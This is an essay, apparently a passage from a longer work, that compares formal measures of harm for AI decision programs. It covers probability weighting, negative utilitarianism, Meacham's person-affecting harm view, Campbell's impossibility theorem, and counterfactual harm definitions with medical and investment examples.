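A context u is one complete way the background facts could be, and Pr(u) is its probability. QH(u) is the quantity of harm that the action causes the person in that context, measured against a default level of utility. The function w replaces each probability with a weight between 0 and 1. If w leaves every probability unchanged, the result is ordinary expected harm. A policy's score is the sum of the results for everyone it affects.

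Suppose w converts the one-in-a-million risk to 0 for driving and to five in a million for gas. Using the earlier points, C scores 0 in the pharmacy case and 25,000,000 in the gas case. B scores 10,000,000, so it is worse than C in the pharmacy case and better than C in the gas case.

This doesn't yet make A worse than B, because one death still scores only 1,000,000. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating this as a matter of fairness. They add a fixed penalty when a policy harms some identifiable group much more than the average person, and the group can be a single individual. A penalty of 20,000,000 gives a consistent ranking:

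| Outcome | Harm score |
|---|---|
| C, with gas | 25,000,000 |
| A, with the penalty | 21,000,000 |
| B | 10,000,000 |
| C, with driving | 0 |

But eleven million headaches would score 22,000,000, more than the death. However large the penalty for a death is, enough headaches will exceed it. The measure therefore implies, as Norcross argues, that enough headaches outweigh a death, and it differs from his view only in how many it takes.

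The weights plausibly explain why people judge the two scenarios differently, but they are a worse guide to what a program should do. They give the pharmacy trips a score of 0 even though the trips will kill five people on average. Beckers and colleagues themselves cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who observed that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, presumably because they overweighted the risk of another attack. This significantly increased deaths, and a program that used the same weights would have recommended driving.

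### Splitting one context into two

The formula also has a mathematical problem. It weights each context's probability separately, so the score depends on how finely the modeller divides up the possibilities.

Suppose a car could make a manoeuvre that does 1,000 points of harm if another car is coming and none otherwise. The chance of another car is 1 in 10,000. Let w be the square root, which makes small probabilities count for more. The weight is then 0.01 and the manoeuvre scores 10.

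Now the modeller specifies that the other car is equally likely to be red or blue, which makes no difference to anyone. The one harmful context becomes two, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000 and a weight of about 0.0071. Each contributes about 7.1 points, so the manoeuvre now scores about 14.1.

This can change which manoeuvre the program chooses. A safe alternative that is certain to do 12 points of harm scores about 12.1 before the split and 12.2 after it. The program chooses the risky manoeuvre in the simple model and the safe one in the detailed model, although the road is the same.

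Distinguishing more colours makes the problem worse. With 10,000 equally likely colours, the manoeuvre scores 1,000, the same as if the full harm were certain. A function that ignores small probabilities has the opposite problem. If w treats anything below one in a million as 0, then splitting the outcome by 200 possible colours of the other car can reduce the score for the danger to 0.

An obvious repair is to group all contexts with the same amount of harm before applying w. The colours then stop mattering, but a less harmful manoeuvre can get a higher score. Suppose red cars are slightly lighter, so that hitting one does 900 points of harm instead of 1,000. The manoeuvre is now less harmful in one case and no more harmful in any other. But because the two amounts differ, the program weights them separately, and the score rises from 10 to about 13.4.

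Rank-dependent weighting, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, avoids both problems by applying w to the probability of suffering *at least* a given amount of harm. The program lists the possible harms from worst to least bad, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The worst harm gets the weight w(p₁), the next gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and each later harm gets the increase in w from adding its probability to the running total.

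If both colours do 1,000 points of harm, blue gets a weight of about 0.0071 and red gets about 0.0029. Together they make 0.01, so the score is still 10. However many colours there are, their weights add up to w(1/10,000). If red cars do only 900 points of harm, the score falls to about 9.7, as it should. The weights for all possible outcomes add up to 1, so a harm of 12 that is sure to happen scores 12.

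A program can use this method and still rank its options completely and transitively, as long as the amount of harm in each option doesn't depend on which other options are available. But the method doesn't help with the claim that C is two different risks. With a single function w, the drivers and the people exposed to the gas get the same score, because they face the same chance of the same harm. To score them differently, the program would need one function for familiar dangers and another for frightening new ones, and its designer would have to decide which applies to a crash in a driverless car.

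## Minimising total harm when the choice decides who exists

Norcross's drivers and Dougherty's patients exist whatever anyone decides. When a choice also determines who will exist, a harm measure has to account for people who exist under only some of the options. A measure that adds up welfare counts the absence of each happy person as a loss, which leads to the repugnant conclusion. A machine told to minimise harm might seem able to easily avoid this conclusion by ignoring happiness and adding up only suffering.

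### Minimising suffering

Philosophers call the rule of minimising total suffering negative utilitarianism. Karl Popper had suggested aiming for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Suppose that each of 8 billion people has 5 units of suffering and 500 units of happiness still to come. If the ruler uses the weapon, there will be no more suffering. Otherwise there will be at least 40 billion units, so under negative utilitarianism the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought that using it would plainly be wicked.

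Popper had two other principles, to tolerate the tolerant and to allow no tyranny, which a ruler who killed everyone would presumably break. Smart answered that anyone who takes the principle about suffering seriously should let it override the other two in this case.

Minimising total suffering is as consistent as maximising total welfare, and for the same reason. But total suffering cannot fall below 0, and an empty world scores 0, so no option can rank above an empty world.

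In the best-known reply to Smart, *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) accepts all this but points out that traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, also recommends killing everyone in some cases. Killing 8 billion people with a future welfare of 50 each and replacing them with 8 billion new beings at 51 would raise the total from 400 billion to 408 billion, so traditional utilitarianism would require it, even if the people killed were living in a paradise. It would also require some killings that negative utilitarianism forbids, such as replacing everyone with a larger population that has more suffering but also much more happiness. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Gustafsson accepts that many common objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts that apply to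 traditional utilitarianism, and has looked for new ones that don't.

Knutsson's reply is relevant to choosing between these two theories, but it doesn't help a designer who wants a machine that would refuse both killings.

### Counting only what someone loses

Intuitively, each of the ruler's victims loses 500 units of happiness. A measure can count this loss without counting a loss to people who never exist if it recognises two kinds of harm. An option results in comparative harm to someone who would also exist under another option and be better off there. It results in existential harm to someone who has negative welfare and would not have been created under another option.

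These definitions fit the procreation asymmetry, the common belief that, other things being equal, it is wrong to create a person who will be miserable but not wrong to decline to create a person who would be happy. The miserable person suffers an existential harm, but declining to create the happy person harms no one, because that person never exists. Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, argues that the asymmetry seems intuitive at first but loses its appeal on reflection.

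Meacham (2012), in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, builds a harm measure on this idea, the Harm Minimizing View. It has three steps:

1. For each person, find the highest welfare she has under any available option, counting 0 for options under which she doesn't exist. This is her peak.
2. For each option, take everyone who exists under it and work out how far each of them is below her peak.
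3. Add up these shortfalls. An option is permissible if no other option has a smaller sum.

In symbols, the harm of option x is the sum, over everyone who exists under x, of (peak welfare − welfare under x).

Suppose we can create nobody, or create two people, one with welfare of +5 and the other with −5. The happy person is as well off as she could be, so she isn't harmed. The unhappy person could have been left uncreated, which counts as 0, so she is 5 below her best outcome. Creating the pair therefore does 5 units of harm and creating nobody does none, so minimising total harm favours creating nobody, even if the happy person's welfare were +5,000.

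### Pairing people with counterparts

A measure like this has trouble with an example of Parfit's. A 14-year-old girl can have a child now, who will have a hard life at welfare 5, or wait until she is 21 and have a child at welfare 10. Most people think she should wait, for the child's sake. But waiting would not give the earlier child a better life, because the later child would be a different person. Having a child now therefore harms nobody, and the measure permits it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

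Meacham's solution is to treat the two children as one person for the purpose of measuring harm. He does this with what he calls saturating counterpart relations, which pair the people in one outcome with people in another according to four conditions:

- Nobody has more than one counterpart in the other outcome, and no two people share one.
- People who already exist at the time of the choice are paired with themselves.
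- As many people as possible have a counterpart.
- If several pairings meet these conditions, the measure uses one that gives the option the lowest harm.

The two children are now counterparts, so having the child at 14 does 5 units of harm and waiting does none.

The fourth condition matters when the populations differ in size. Suppose one option creates a person at 10 and another creates two people, at 10 and 5. Pairing the person at 5 with the one at 10 in the first option would give the larger population 5 units of harm. The condition instead requires pairing the person at 10 in one option with the person at 10 in the other, so neither option does any harm and both are permissible.

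The pairing also blocks the repugnant conclusion. If we can create either ten people with a welfare of 100 each or a huge population with a welfare of 1 each, ten members of the huge population have counterparts at 100. Each of those ten is 99 units worse off than their counterpart, so creating the huge population causes 990 units of harm, whatever its size, while creating the ten people at 100 causes none.

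Meacham's measure even gives the popular verdict on each comparison in the mere addition paradox. He uses these populations:

| Population | People and welfare | Harm when all three are available |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 at 10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 10 at 10 and 10 at 5 | 40 |
| Equal | 20 at 9 | 10 |

If only Small and Mixed are available, the measure permits either. It requires choosing Equal over Mixed, because Mixed leaves ten people 4 short and Equal leaves ten people only 1 short. It requires Small when the alternative is Equal, and also when all three are available. The measure is therefore menu dependent, since adding Equal to the choice between Small and Mixed makes Mixed impermissible.

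Meacham regards this as a strength. He proves that anyone who keeps the three verdicts, and holds that some option is always permissible, has to accept menu dependence. He adds that the impossibility theorems of Arrhenius and others don't threaten his view, because they assume a ranking of populations that stays the same whatever else is available.

The measure can also produce a cycle if a program applies it to two options at a time. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, gives this example:

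| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 100 | not created | not created |
| Equal trio | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Unequal trio | 95 | 125 | 125 |

The equal trio beats Adam alone, because Adam gains 5 and nobody loses. The unequal trio beats the equal one, because Adam loses 10 while Eve and Cain gain 20 each. But Adam alone beats the unequal trio, because Adam is 5 worse off in that trio and people who never exist don't count as harmed. A program that compared the plans in pairs could loop like the car with the 5-point rule. If it scores all three together, the harms are 5 for Adam alone, 40 for the equal trio and 10 for the unequal trio, so it chooses Adam alone. Meacham's measure therefore ranks consistently within one option set, but the program must have the whole set before it starts.

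### Why the least harmful future can be an empty one

Meacham's measure counts the loss to Smart's victims, but using the weapon can still minimise total harm. If 8 billion people would each lose 500 units, using it does 4 trillion units of harm. Suppose that, without it, a trillion people in later generations would have lives worth −5 units each. Creating them does 5 trillion units of harm, so using the weapon is less harmful. Adding any number of happy people to those generations would not change the result.

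The same problem arises even when no one is killed. In one of Thomas's cases, we can create nobody, or create Eve and Cain at welfare 10 and Abel at −1. Creating Abel does 1 unit of harm, so minimising total harm requires us to create nobody. In another case, Adam can live alone at 10 or share the world with Eve and Cain, with all three at 9. Sharing the world would leave Adam 1 unit worse off, so he must live alone. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to let humanity continue if that made the people now alive even slightly worse off.

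Meacham gives several replies to the worry about extinction. Our reactions may come from other beliefs, such as that people have a right to have children or that our species is valuable in itself. In real life, declining to have a child also changes the future in ways that harm some people. To remove these distractions, he imagines a deity who can add two people to a world already full of happy ones. One would be extremely happy and the other would have a life just short of worth living. By his measure, the deity should not add them, and Meacham no longer finds this verdict wrong.

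Thomas is open to the idea that other values count in favour of humanity's survival. But he points out that they would have to outweigh the harm of potentially trillions of bad lives, with all the good lives left out of the calculation.

Matching people with counterparts creates another problem, even when nobody's life is bad. In a case Meacham takes from James Patten, we can create nobody, a pair of people at welfare levels 5 and 10, or a pair at 6 and 9. The measure matches the person at 5 with the one at 6, and the person at 10 with the one at 9. Whichever pair we create, one person is 1 unit worse off than their counterpart, so creating either pair does 1 unit of harm. Creating nobody does none, so the measure requires that.

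The same thing happens on a large scale. Suppose a program is comparing two plans for a future city of two million people. Under one plan, half would live at 80 and half at 90, while under the other, everyone would live at 85. Each plan leaves a million people 5 short of their counterparts under the other, so each does 5 million units of harm. To minimise total harm, the program should recommend that nobody ever live there.

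Meacham thinks we find this odd because creating either pair would be permissible if the only alternative were to create nobody, and we wrongly assume that adding a third option can't change that. He compares it with a choice between creating nobody, a pair at 5 and 10, or a pair at 10 and 20, where we readily accept that the option of creating the better-off pair makes it wrong to create the worse-off one. But there we may still create the better-off pair. In Patten's case neither pair is better for everyone, yet the two options together make it wrong to create anyone.

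### When nobody knows who will be harmed

Meacham also replies that a child's future is uncertain, and that we might measure harm by her expected welfare. Thomas shows that it is hard to make any version of this work.

The simplest measure is the expected amount of harm. Suppose that Eve, if created, would have a welfare of 100 if a coin lands on heads or tails, but −1 if it lands on its edge, which has a one-in-a-billion chance. Creating her has an expected harm of a billionth of a unit, and not creating her has none. Minimising expected harm therefore rules out creating her. Since any child might have a bad life, it would rule out having children at all.

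If we compare Eve's expected welfare under each option instead, we need a number for the possibility that she doesn't exist. Suppose the number is 0, and we have these two options:

- Adam and Eve both exist for certain, at 10 each.
- Adam exists at 15, and Eve exists only if the coin lands on its edge, also at 15.

Eve's expected welfare is 10 under one option and almost 0 under the other. The measure counts this difference as a loss of nearly 10, which is more than Adam's gain of 5, so it requires us to create Eve. But the asymmetry was supposed to mean that nobody has to create happy people. An exception for people who are certain not to exist would not cover Eve, because she still has a one-in-a-billion chance of existing under the other option.

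The other possibility is to count only the cases in which Eve exists. Suppose one option makes her exist for certain at −10, and the other makes her exist at −11 only if the coin lands on its edge. Since −10 is better than −11, the measure ranks the first option higher, even though it makes her miserable for certain.

Thomas also connects uncertainty with extinction. Suppose we can create Ann, Bea and Cat, and a die will decide which of them lives at −1 while the other two live at 10. Each has an expected welfare of about 6.3, so creating each of them looks like a good bet for her. But however the die falls, two people will live at 10 and one at −1, just as with Eve, Cain and Abel. It is hard to defend a measure that allows each bet but forbids the result that the bets together are certain to produce. Thomas concludes that good lives should be able to offset bad ones. On this view, we may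 create a group of people whose lives are good on average, but we don't have to.

### Ross's Case

Even when there is no uncertainty and nobody minds an empty future, minimising total harm can go badly wrong. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, gives a version of an example by the philosopher Jacob Ross:

| Option | Anne | Bob | Total harm | Total harm without Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
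| 1 | 1 | not created | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 | 0 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 | (unavailable) |

Anne's peak is 10 and Bob's is 1,000. Option 1 leaves Anne 9 short of her peak, Option 2 leaves Bob 990 short of his, and Option 3 leaves Anne 2,010 short of hers, so we must choose Option 1. Without Option 3, Bob's peak would be 10, so Option 2 would do no harm and we would have to choose it.

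Option 3 would ruin Anne's life, and nobody thinks we should choose it. Yet under the measure, its availability makes a world in which Anne is barely above 0 and Bob doesn't exist preferable to one with two good lives. This result depends on how happy Bob would be in a world we will never create. If Option 3 gave him 15 instead of 1,000, Option 2 would do only 5 units of harm and would be the required choice.

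Only Bob has a complaint against Option 2, and it makes little sense for him to press it. We could reply that the only acceptable way to avoid his loss is not to create him, and he would presumably prefer his good life at 10. The philosopher Joe Horton calls this a backfiring objection. Campbell uses Ross's term "improvable life" for a life that could have been better, and calls the general fault the problem of improvable life avoidance.

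The verdict looks even stranger when the options are compared in pairs. Option 2 beats Option 1, with total harm of 0 against 9, and beats Option 3, with 990 against 2,010. Voting theorists call an option that wins all its pairwise comparisons a Condorcet winner, and Thomas thinks that an acceptable rule must always choose it. Option 1 also beats Option 3, so there is no cycle that could excuse the failure to choose Option 2. Minimax regret had the same fault in the case of Ann and Bo.

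### Letting people object only when it is reasonable

Michael McDermott and Joe Horton have each proposed a rule that avoids this result. Both rules permit an option if nobody can reasonably object to it, but they define a reasonable objection differently.

McDermott's rule, as Campbell states it, lets a person object to an option if some alternative would be better for her and do less total harm. In Ross's Case, Bob can't object to Option 2, because Option 3 does more total harm. Anne can object to Option 3, since Option 2 is better for her and does less harm. She can't object to Option 1, because it does 9 units of harm and Option 2 does 990. So the rule permits both Option 1 and Option 2. This is an improvement, but it still lets us choose Option 1, which is worse for Anne than Option 2 and in which Bob doesn't exist.

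Horton's rule has more conditions. Someone who exists under option A, and hasn't consented to it, can reasonably object if there is an alternative B for which all of the following hold:

1. B is better for her than A.
2. B gives a larger total of welfare than A to the people who exist under A, counting 0 for any who don't exist under B.
3. The people who exist under B have a larger total there than the people who exist under A have under A.
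4. Nobody can reasonably object to B.

Anne can now object to Option 1, because Option 2 raises her welfare from 1 to 10 and the total from 1 to 20, and nobody can object to Option 2. Bob can't object to Option 2, because Option 3 would lower the total from 20 to −1,000. Anne can object to Option 3 for the same reason. Horton's rule therefore requires Option 2, which seems right.

The third condition needed a correction. Thornley (2023), in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, considers a choice between leaving Amy alone at 100 and creating a crowd of people at −500 beside her. On the most natural reading of Horton's original wording, we compare how the people who exist under the alternative do in each case. If the alternative is to create nobody, we count only Amy. She has 100 either way, so the total is no larger under the alternative,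 and the crowd can't object to being created with lives of misery. Horton explained to Thornley that he meant the comparison in the list above, which does allow the crowd to object.

Thornley shows that the corrected rule still has trouble with improvable lives. Suppose we can create Amy alone at 1, Amy and Bobby at 49 each, or Bobby alone at 100. Bobby can object to being created with Amy, because creating him alone would raise the total from 98 to 100 and nobody who exists in that case could object. His objection rules out creating both. Amy then can't object to being created alone at 1, because Bobby can object to the only option that is better for her. The rule therefore permits creating Amy with a life barely worth living but forbids creating both of them with much better lives.

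Abelard Podgorski's theory treats the decision as a tournament. It compares options two at a time, adding up people's complaints against each and letting the happiness of newly created people offset some of them. One option defeats another if fewer complaints remain against it. An option is ruled out only if some other option defeats both it and everything it defeats.

This theory has the opposite fault. Suppose Amy can live alone at 100, or live at 0 while Bobby lives at 2. Amy's complaint of 100 outweighs Bobby's answer of 2, so we must choose Amy alone. Now add the option of creating only Bobby, at 1. The shared world defeats this new option, because Bobby is slightly better off in the shared world. Amy alone doesn't defeat it, because the two worlds have nobody in common and neither contains a bad life. Amy alone therefore no longer defeats everything that the shared world defeats, so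 we may now choose the shared world, which leaves Amy at 0 instead of 100. As Thornley says, it is very hard to accept that the chance to make Bobby's life slightly worse could permit this.

### The Sadistic Dominance Case

Campbell found a case that defeats both McDermott's rule and Horton's. Ella exists whatever we do, and Fred exists only if we create him:

| Option | Ella | Fred | Total harm | McDermott's rule | Horton's rule |
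|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | not created | 10 | permitted | permitted |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 999 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 | 11 | forbidden | permitted |

Under Option 1, the only person in the world is miserable. Under Option 2, she and a second person both have good lives. Yet both rules permit Option 1 and forbid Option 2.

On McDermott's rule, Fred can object to Option 2, because Option 3 is better for him and does 11 units of harm instead of 999. Ella can object to Option 3, because Option 1 gives her −9 instead of −10 and does 10 units of harm instead of 11. She can't object to Option 1, because the only option that is better for her, Option 2, does 999. The rule therefore leaves Option 1 as the only permissible choice, as does the plain rule of minimising total harm. This is even worse than the result Campbell points out, which is only that McDermott's rule permits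 Option 1.

On Horton's rule, Ella can't object to Option 3, because both alternatives have a much lower total. Fred can therefore object to Option 2. Ella then can't object to Option 1, because the only option better for her is now objectionable.

Horton could change the rule so that Ella can object to Option 1. If Fred can still object to Option 2, only Option 3 is left, and we have to give Ella a life at −10 to avoid giving her one at −9. If Fred can't object, we may choose Option 2, which seems right. But we can replace Fred with a million people in the same position, each of whom would have 1,000 under Option 3 and only 1 under Option 2. The new rule would have to ignore their losses too, however many people there were.

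### Campbell's impossibility theorem

Campbell proves that no theory of this kind can escape the problem. The theorem covers choices in which only the number of people, their identities and their welfare matter, and sets aside choices between creating different possible people. An option is required if it is the only permissible one. There are five conditions:

- **Harmless Permission.** An option that results in no comparative or existential harm is permissible.
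- **Less-Improvable Life Acceptance.** Suppose that A harms at most one person, that she is worse off under B than under A, and that B is not required when A and B are the only options. Then B doesn't become required when we add further options, as long as A still harms nobody else.
- **Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition.** Suppose that everyone who exists under B has negative welfare. If A makes all of them better off, adds more people and gives everyone the same positive welfare, then B is impermissible.
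- **Limit Permissible Harm.** There is some number of people i and some amount of harm j that set a limit. An option is impermissible if it harms over i more people than every alternative does, and harms each of them by over j units more.
- **No Dilemmas.** At least one option is permissible.

Two of these conditions are reworded to correct slips in Campbell's working paper. The paper describes the person in Less-Improvable Life Acceptance as worse off under A, but the proof applies the condition to someone who is worse off under B. The paper also lets i and j vary with the option set. Limit Permissible Harm would then forbid nothing, because i and j could always be set larger than any difference in the case at hand, so the limit has to be fixed before the options are known.

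Suppose someone sets the limit at a million people and 10,000 units each. We can then build a larger version of the Sadistic Dominance Case that exceeds it:

| Option | Ella | Two million others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | not created |
| 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| 3 | −10 | 20,000 each |

The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that only Options 1 and 3 are available. Option 1 harms nobody, because Ella is better off under it and the others don't exist. By Harmless Permission it is permissible, so Option 3 is not required.
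2. Now add Option 2. Option 1 harms Ella, who could have had 1, but it harms nobody else, and she would be even worse off under Option 3. By Less-Improvable Life Acceptance, Option 3 is still not required.
3. By No Dilemmas, something is permissible. Since Option 3 isn't the only permissible choice, Option 1 or Option 2 must be permissible.
4. Option 1 isn't permissible. Its only inhabitant is miserable, and Option 2 gives her and everyone else a good life. This follows from Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition.
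5. Option 2 isn't permissible either. It leaves two million people 19,999 short, while the other options harm only Ella, by 10 or 11 units. This exceeds the limit in Limit Permissible Harm.

The last two steps contradict the third. Setting a higher limit doesn't help, because we can always create more people and make them happier under Option 3.

The proof doesn't assume that "better than" is transitive, or that outcomes can be ranked at all. It also allows an option's permissibility to depend on which other options are available, except in the way that Less-Improvable Life Acceptance forbids. Meacham's reply to earlier theorems therefore doesn't work here. Like minimising total harm, his measure requires Option 1 in this case, so it violates Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition.

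### What it costs to reject each condition

Campbell thinks the worst response is to give up No Dilemmas and say that every option is wrong. In a true dilemma, neither side of the conflict should override the other, but here some reasons seem clearly stronger than others. Campbell thinks the strongest reason is to avoid Option 1. Calling the case a dilemma would also give a program no guidance.

Critical-level measures already violate Non-Sadistic Dominance Addition, and they also lead to the sadistic conclusion. A designer who gave up the principle would have to accept a machine that may leave the only person in the world miserable when it could have given good lives to her and everyone else who would then exist.

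Someone who rejects Less-Improvable Life Acceptance has to explain how adding Option 2 could oblige us to choose Option 3, which is the worst of the three for Ella. Campbell considers explaining this with two kinds of moral reason. A requiring reason can make an action obligatory, while a permitting reason can only excuse us for going against a requiring one. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) uses this distinction to defend the asymmetry, arguing that we have a requiring reason not to create suffering but only a permitting reason to create happiness.

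In the large case, harm to Ella gives us requiring reasons against both Option 1 and Option 3. Perhaps the happiness of two million people cancels the reason against Option 3, while nothing cancels the reason against Option 1. That would make Option 3 obligatory. Pummer doesn't accept that permitting reasons can create obligations in this indirect way, and Campbell shows where the idea leads:

| Option | Georgia | Hank | Irving |
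|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | not created | not created |
| 2 | 101 | −1,000 | not created |
| 3 | 100 | not created | 1,000 |

Options 1 and 3 both leave Georgia 1 unit short of what she could have had. Irving's happiness would cancel the reason against Option 3, so we would have to choose Option 3 over Option 1. But the two options differ only in that Option 3 creates a happy person, so the explanation conflicts with the asymmetry that these theories are meant to defend.

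Rejecting Limit Permissible Harm may be the least objectionable of these four responses. Michael Otsuka suggests that the complaints of people who will exist anyway take priority over those of people whose existence depends on the choice. If we apply this only when the newly created people have good lives, it selects Option 2 in the large case, which gives Ella a good life. But it does badly in another of Campbell's cases, in which Josie will exist whatever we do. We can create no one else and leave her at 100, raise her to 101 and create a million people at 1, or create the million people and give everyone 99. Absolute priority for Josie requires the second option. She gains 2 units compared with the equal world, and a million people lose 98 each. Campbell thinks this would be wrong even if there were only one other person.

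Negative utilitarianism escapes the problem in the same way. In the large case, the three options contain 9, 0 and 10 units of suffering, so it selects Option 2 however many people lose by it. It also meets the other four conditions. An option that harms nobody in either of the two recognised ways never contains more suffering than an alternative, and because each option's total suffering is fixed, adding another option can't make an existing one obligatory. In Josie's case nobody has a bad life, so negative utilitarianism permits all three options, including the one that leaves a million people at 1.

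That leaves Harmless Permission, which one might doubt because pain and injury may be harms in themselves, as Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin have argued, even when the victim could not have been better off. Ella's life at −9 would then count as harmful even if her only alternative were −10. Campbell doubts that this objection helps, because the proof requires only the claim that, when Options 1 and 3 are the only ones, we don't have to make Ella worse off to create happy people. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry will find that claim hard to deny, since we could hardly have a duty to hurt someone to create people we have no duty to create.

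A measure that adds up all welfare does deny it. With two million people at 20,000 each, it requires Option 3 from the start, but it also treats declining to create a happy person as wrong. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, think their version of the theorem points in this direction. They were answering the argument that people in rich countries shouldn't have children because of the carbon emissions. That argument counts the harm from the emissions but gives no weight to the good life the child would have.

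## Measuring harm against a default

Under Meacham's measure, a wonderful but unacceptable option can make every other option look harmful, as in Ross's Case. Two definitions of harm written for AI systems limit such comparisons by using a default. *Counterfactual harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, uses a default action, and Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility. Both definitions apply to people who exist whatever the agent does.

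### A default action

Richens and colleagues start with a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients recover, but doctors consistently prefer Treatment 1 because the treatment itself kills nobody.

In their causal model, three independent facts determine what happens to a patient. Half of patients would recover untreated, 40% don't respond to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. This gives six groups:

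| Share of patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | lives | lives | lives |
| 10% | lives | lives | dies |
| 24% | dies | lives | lives |
| 6% | dies | lives | dies |
| 16% | dies | dies | lives |
| 4% | dies | dies | dies |

Their formula for the harm that an action does is:

h(a, x, y) = the sum, over all outcomes y\*, of P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

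Here a is the action, x is the context, such as the patient's medical history, and y is the outcome. The default action is ā, and y\* is an outcome it might have led to. P(y\* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y\*, given what actually happened. U is the patient's utility. If the patient would have done worse under the default, the max makes the harm 0 instead of negative. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it.

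Suppose survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment. A treatment then harms the patients who die on it but would have lived untreated. Treatment 1 harms 0% of patients, because everyone who dies on it would also have died untreated. Treatment 2 harms the 10% (0.5 × 0.2) who are allergic to it and would have recovered untreated.

The two treatments have the same expected utility. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms nobody, while Treatment 2 saves 40% and harms 10%, so both improve on no treatment by 30 percentage points. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an action's expected utility minus that of the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. To give harm extra weight, they have the agent maximise the expected value of U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent then accepts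 one more unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers Treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

They also tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average improvement.

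### Why outcome statistics are not enough

A designer might try to avoid harm without using counterfactuals, for instance by penalising actions with unpredictable results. Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. They call an action "strictly harmful" if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

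Their theorem concerns three actions, one of them the default, whose utilities overlap, meaning that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any other. For every factual objective, the way these actions lead to outcomes can change so that some policy maximises the objective but is strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change.

Suppose 80% of patients survive on either drug A or drug B, and half would survive untreated. In one environment, everyone who dies on A would have died anyway, and everyone who dies on B would have lived, so A harms nobody and B harms 20% of patients. In another environment, A harms 20% and B harms nobody. Clinical trials would give the same results in both environments, so a factual objective would score the drugs the same way. If it scores one drug higher, that drug is the harmful one in one of the environments. If it scores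 them equally, it allows the harmful drug in both.

The assumption that utilities overlap is mild. In the medical example, it would fail only if a patient preferred dying with treatment to living without it. The theorem also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome, and that each context has a default action.

However, the theorem shows only that a bad environment exists, not that an agent is likely to encounter one, and the proof constructs an environment in which all three actions have exactly the same expected utility. An agent that maximises the user's own expected utility can be strictly harmful only when there is such a tie, because otherwise no other action has at least as much expected utility as the one it chooses. This agent may still do a lot of harm for a tiny gain, as with the drug doses, but that doesn't count as strictly harmful.

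Other factual objectives can fail even when no actions tie. In one of their examples, Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects a return of 100, with a standard deviation of 100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly 10 dollars to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the 80. Suppose the assistant is risk-averse and scores each action by its expected return minus 0.004 times the variance. The trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, the best multiplier scores 62.5, and cancelling scores highest, at 80.

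It therefore cancels, although the trade would give Alice 30 dollars more on average and could never make her worse off than if her investment were left alone. Cancelling has an expected harm of about 51 dollars compared with leaving the investment alone, because she misses the good returns. An assistant that maximises U − λh makes the trade if λ is above about 12. With a smaller λ, it multiplies the investment by 20.

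But avoiding harm by this definition requires knowledge that no trial can provide. With drugs A and B, a harm-averse agent also has to know which environment it is in. When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the most harm the data allow. The share of patients harmed can't exceed either the share who would live under the default or the share who die on the treatment. This limit is 20% for both Treatment 1 and Treatment 2, so the two are tied again. An agent with a λ above 1.5 would then treat nobody rather than use Treatment 1, which in fact harms no one.

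Someone auditing an AI system faces the same limit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who sees only the system's decisions and their results can at best find a range for the harm the system expects to do. The range would be 0% to 20% for either treatment, even if the system predicted the recovery rates perfectly.

### A default level of utility

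Beckers and colleagues define the harm that an action does to one person, when nothing is uncertain, as:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u(o) is the utility of what happened, u(o′) is the utility of what would have happened under another action, and d is the default utility. If several alternatives qualify, the harm is the largest value any of them gives. If the action did not cause the outcome, the harm is 0.

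Their example of a restaurant tip shows why the min is needed. The bill is 100 dollars, the customary tip is 20, and each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, so the default is 0.2. If Alice has only 5 dollars with her and tips 1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could not have given more than 5. If she has 30 dollars and tips 20, the harm is 0. The waiter would have preferred all 30, but failing to give more than the default doesn't count as harm.

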